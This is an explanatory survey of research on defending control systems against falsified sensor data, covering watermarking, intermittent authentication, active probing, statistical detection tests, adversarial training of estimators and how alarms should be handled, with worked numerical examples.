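Weerakkody and colleagues propose the moving target, a defence based on a different secret, against attackers who can read and change every command and reading. The defender attaches extra components whose behaviour depends on the real state and changes at every step according to a secret random seed. Extra sensors measure these components. An attacker who falsifies the ordinary readings must also produce matching extra readings, which requires the seed. In the water-tank simulation, the attacker added a constant to the commands and tried to subtract its effect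 from the readings. An attacker who knew the changing parameters remained perfectly stealthy, but one who knew only their distribution was easy to detect. The defence requires additional hardware and works only as long as the seed stays secret.

### Readings that the attacker can't forge

A sensor can instead send a reading with a message authentication code, a short string computed from the reading and a secret key. An attacker without the key can't produce a matching code for an altered reading. The codes use computing time and bandwidth that small control systems may lack, so it would help if only some readings needed them.

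Khazraei and Pajic (2020), in *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication*, prove that occasional codes are enough to keep the error bounded under any stealthy attack. The attacker may control every sensor's connection and know the entire design, including when the authenticated readings will come. The estimator looks for the state that explains a window of readings with the fewest attacked sensors, and raises an alarm if it needs any. The result has these conditions:

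- the system is linear, and the noise never exceeds a known size;
- the sensors that send codes are together sufficient to determine the state, and each sends an authenticated reading at least once in every interval of some fixed length;
- the detector also compares each new estimate with a prediction from the previous one, or else consecutive windows share enough readings to determine the state.

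Without the last condition, a single false reading can cause an arbitrarily large error without raising an alarm, even in a stable system. The proof also requires that the authenticated readings alone determine the state. A poorly timed schedule of authenticated readings could prevent this. For example, a vibration measured exactly once per cycle gives the same reading every time, so it looks like no vibration.

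In the paper's simulation, a vehicle followed a circular path using one position sensor and two speed sensors, with readings every hundredth of a second. The attacker controlled all three sensors. When no readings carried authentication codes, the attack forced the vehicle off its path. When one in ten did, the vehicle followed the path well and the estimation error stayed small. When one in a hundred did, the error was larger but still bounded.

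The theorem's limit on damage applies only to attacks that stay undetected. An attacker who accepts detection can act between two authenticated readings. In an unstable system with a = 1.1, an error of 3 units grows to about 8 in ten steps and to about 350 in fifty, so keeping the interval short matters far more than keeping it finite.

Authentication codes can expose changes to a sensor's message, but not interference with what the sensor measures. Weerakkody and colleagues note that someone who heats the air around a temperature sensor makes it send a false reading with a valid code.

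### Commands that reveal the attacked sensor

Watermarks and codes require preparation before the attack. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, by Axel Andersson and György Dán, describes a test that a controller can run once it suspects a particular sensor. The controller uses a second filter that excludes that sensor. From the commands that are safe according to both filters, it chooses the one for which their predictions of the next measurement differ most, relative to the noise. It then updates the probability that the sensor is under attack, based on which filter's prediction was closer. If this probability gets high enough, the controller stops using the sensor.

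The method works only on systems where a command's effect depends on the state, such as a pole balancing on a cart. In the lane-keeping example, steering moves both predictions by the same amount, so no command would tell them apart.

Probing disturbs the system, so it is worthwhile only when the result could change the controller's verdict. Suppose an ordinary test flags 60 per cent of attacked sensors and 20 per cent of healthy ones, while a probe flags 90 and 5 per cent. If the probability of an attack is 50 per cent, probing lowers the chance of a wrong verdict from 30 to 7.5 per cent. If that probability is below about 5 per cent or above about 90, probing makes no difference, because neither result would change the verdict. Andersson and Dán prove that in a simplified model of this kind, the best policy probes throughout one such middle range, and possibly outside it. In their main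 simulations, the tuned range of attack probabilities was 50 to 59 per cent.

Each simulation ran a pole on a cart for ten seconds, with 50 runs per type of attack. The attacker added constant biases to a wheel encoder, to the encoder and an inertial unit at overlapping times, or to those two and a camera in turn. The new method dropped the pole much less often than the alternatives, and the version with probing did best. The alternatives included an ordinary filter, three versions of the weighted filter built for outliers, and a filter that ignored every sensor after an alarm. In the longer attacks, all of these alternatives dropped the pole in every run. The weighted filters and the one that ignored its sensors came to rely on predictions, which drifted.

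Probing helped most when the attack on one sensor ended while the attack on another continued. The passive version kept treating the encoder as suspect after it had become reliable again, because alarms alone couldn't quickly show which sensor was causing them.

These attacks were easy to notice, however, because the biases began abruptly. The method starts from the alarms of a cumulative-sum detector, so an attacker who phases in a bias slowly, or reverses innovations, may cause too few extra alarms for the probability to reach the range in which the controller probes. Andersson and Dán also tuned that range against simulated attackers who used biases of a fixed size.

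### How long does a better test need?

In the lane-keeping example, once the filter has absorbed the constant bias of 2, the innovations provide only about 0.02 nats of evidence per step. With a false alarm probability of e⁻¹⁰, the best test would catch the bias 71 per cent of the time after about 500 steps and 95 per cent of the time after about 780.

An attack of 500 steps would last 25 seconds on the collision-warning system, which takes 20 readings per second, and about 35 hours on the yacht's detector, which runs one test every 250 seconds.

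Most of this evidence is in the sign of the innovations, so the choice of test makes an enormous difference.

| What the test uses | Evidence per step | Steps to reach e⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chi-squared alarms | 0.0002 | 46,000 |
| Size of each innovation | 0.0004 | 26,000 |
| Size and sign of each innovation | 0.02 | 500 |

A cumulative-sum test on squared innovations belongs in the middle row, while one that sums the innovations themselves belongs in the last row. The defender can run two tests of the second kind, one for each direction of bias, with almost no effort.

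An attacker who knows about this test can use a smaller bias. Halving the bias halves the shift in the estimate but quadruples the detection time, to about 2,000 steps. The attacker can also stop before the test has collected enough evidence. Detection time depends even more on the system itself. With a = 0.99 instead of 0.9, the original bias would take 50,000 steps to detect, and with a = 1, waiting longer would not help.

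Whiteness tests check for correlations between innovations, which tests of size ignore. In *When Stealth Requires Memory*, ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed work out when whiteness tests can detect an attack that reverses the signs of innovations. Tests of size, including cumulative-sum versions, cannot detect the attack whatever the noise, and whiteness tests cannot detect it under Gaussian noise. In the Gaussian case, given the sizes of the innovations, each sign is independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, so reversing some of the signs doesn't change their distribution.

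This can fail if the sensor occasionally makes large errors. In the lane-keeping example, suppose an error makes one innovation about +20. The filter moves its estimate 12 units too far, so the next innovation will be about −11. A large innovation therefore tends to be followed by one with the opposite sign, but smaller innovations offset this pattern, so the overall correlation is zero. If an attacker reverses the sign of the +20 but not the −11, the two have the same sign and the overall correlation is no longer zero.

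An attacker changes the correlation between neighbouring innovations only by reversing one of a pair and not the other, so reversing every innovation leaves it intact. Ud din and colleagues simulated sensor noise in which 5 per cent of readings came from a distribution with 25 times the usual variance. A whiteness test on 5,000 innovations, with a 1 per cent false alarm rate, detected the most damaging partial reversals in 13 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on how many innovations the attacker could change. Under Gaussian noise, it detected them in at most 2.4 per cent of cases.

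The paper also describes an attacker who adapts to the whiteness test by changing which innovations to reverse. This attacker kept 80 to 96 per cent of the damage and lowered the detection rate by a factor of 2.3 to 71. A whiteness test takes little enough computation to be worth running, but it can't replace a watermark or authentication.

### Training networks on attacked inputs

Estimators that use neural networks have an additional weakness, because tiny changes to many pixels can add up. The standard remedy is adversarial training. For each training example, the developer searches for the small change to the input that increases the network's error most, then trains the network to give the right answer anyway:

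minimise the average of [ the largest loss from any change of up to ε per input value ]

Adversarial training can make an estimator harder to mislead but less accurate when there is no attack. Suppose a linear estimator receives one clear reading of the state, with a noise variance of 1, and 10,000 faint readings, each equal to a hundredth of the state plus noise of the same variance. Together, the faint readings are as informative as the clear one, so ordinary training gives them the same weight as a group, and the error variance is 0.5. But an attacker who adds 0.1 to every reading shifts the estimate by about 5 units, because the changes to the faint readings add up. Adversarial training against changes of up to ε = 0.1 per reading puts almost all the weight on the clear reading. The same attack then shifts the estimate by only about 0.1, but the error variance without an attack doubles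 to about 1.

An input check could also catch this attack by comparing the two sources, because the faint readings now correspond to a state 10 units higher than before. But if the attacker adds only 0.01 to each reading, the estimate shifts by 0.5, and a check with a 5 per cent false alarm rate detects the attack 11 per cent of the time.

Adversarial training prepares a network for changes of a particular kind and size, so an attacker's obvious response is to make larger or different ones. Arce and colleagues found protection against other kinds of attack, but in models that label individual inputs, not in estimators that follow a state over time. Training also can't help if the false image is exactly what the camera would have recorded in another state, since the network can't produce two different outputs for the same image.

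Smoothing the images, testing a network's internal features and monitoring surprise work best against attackers who don't plan for them. A developer who relies on one of these defences should test it against an attacker who knows exactly how it works.

### What should an alarm do?

The right response to an alarm depends on how often the alarm is false. At 20 readings per second, a test that decides once every 500 steps, with a false alarm probability of e⁻¹⁰ per decision, would raise a false alarm about once every six days of continuous driving. That rate is acceptable if the alarm starts a watermark or makes the sensors authenticate every reading for a minute, but not if it makes the car brake hard.

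Defenders also learn different things from different alarms. An invalid authentication code identifies the message to discard. A watermark test on all the sensors together may show that the readings don't respond to the commands but not which sensor is at fault, so the operator may have to check an independent instrument or bring the system to a safe stop. A shifted average is a reason to investigate before blaming anyone, because it may come from a miscalibrated sensor as easily as from an attacker.

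A discarded sensor's past measurements still affect the current estimate, so Andersson and Dán's controller stores recent estimates and measurements. It then reruns the filter from an earlier estimate without the suspected sensor. If detection takes 500 steps and the controller stores only the last 100, the rerun starts from an estimate the attack has already corrupted. This hardly matters in the lane-keeping example, where an old error shrinks by a tenth per step, but in a random walk the error would persist until another position sensor corrected it.

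An attacker may want to cause an alarm. If the lane-keeping system responds by ignoring its only sensor, its error variance rises from 0.6 to 3.6 within five steps, even if the attacker does nothing more. The filter that ignored every sensor after an alarm had the same problem in the pole-balancing tests, although the researchers gave it the exact time each attack ended.
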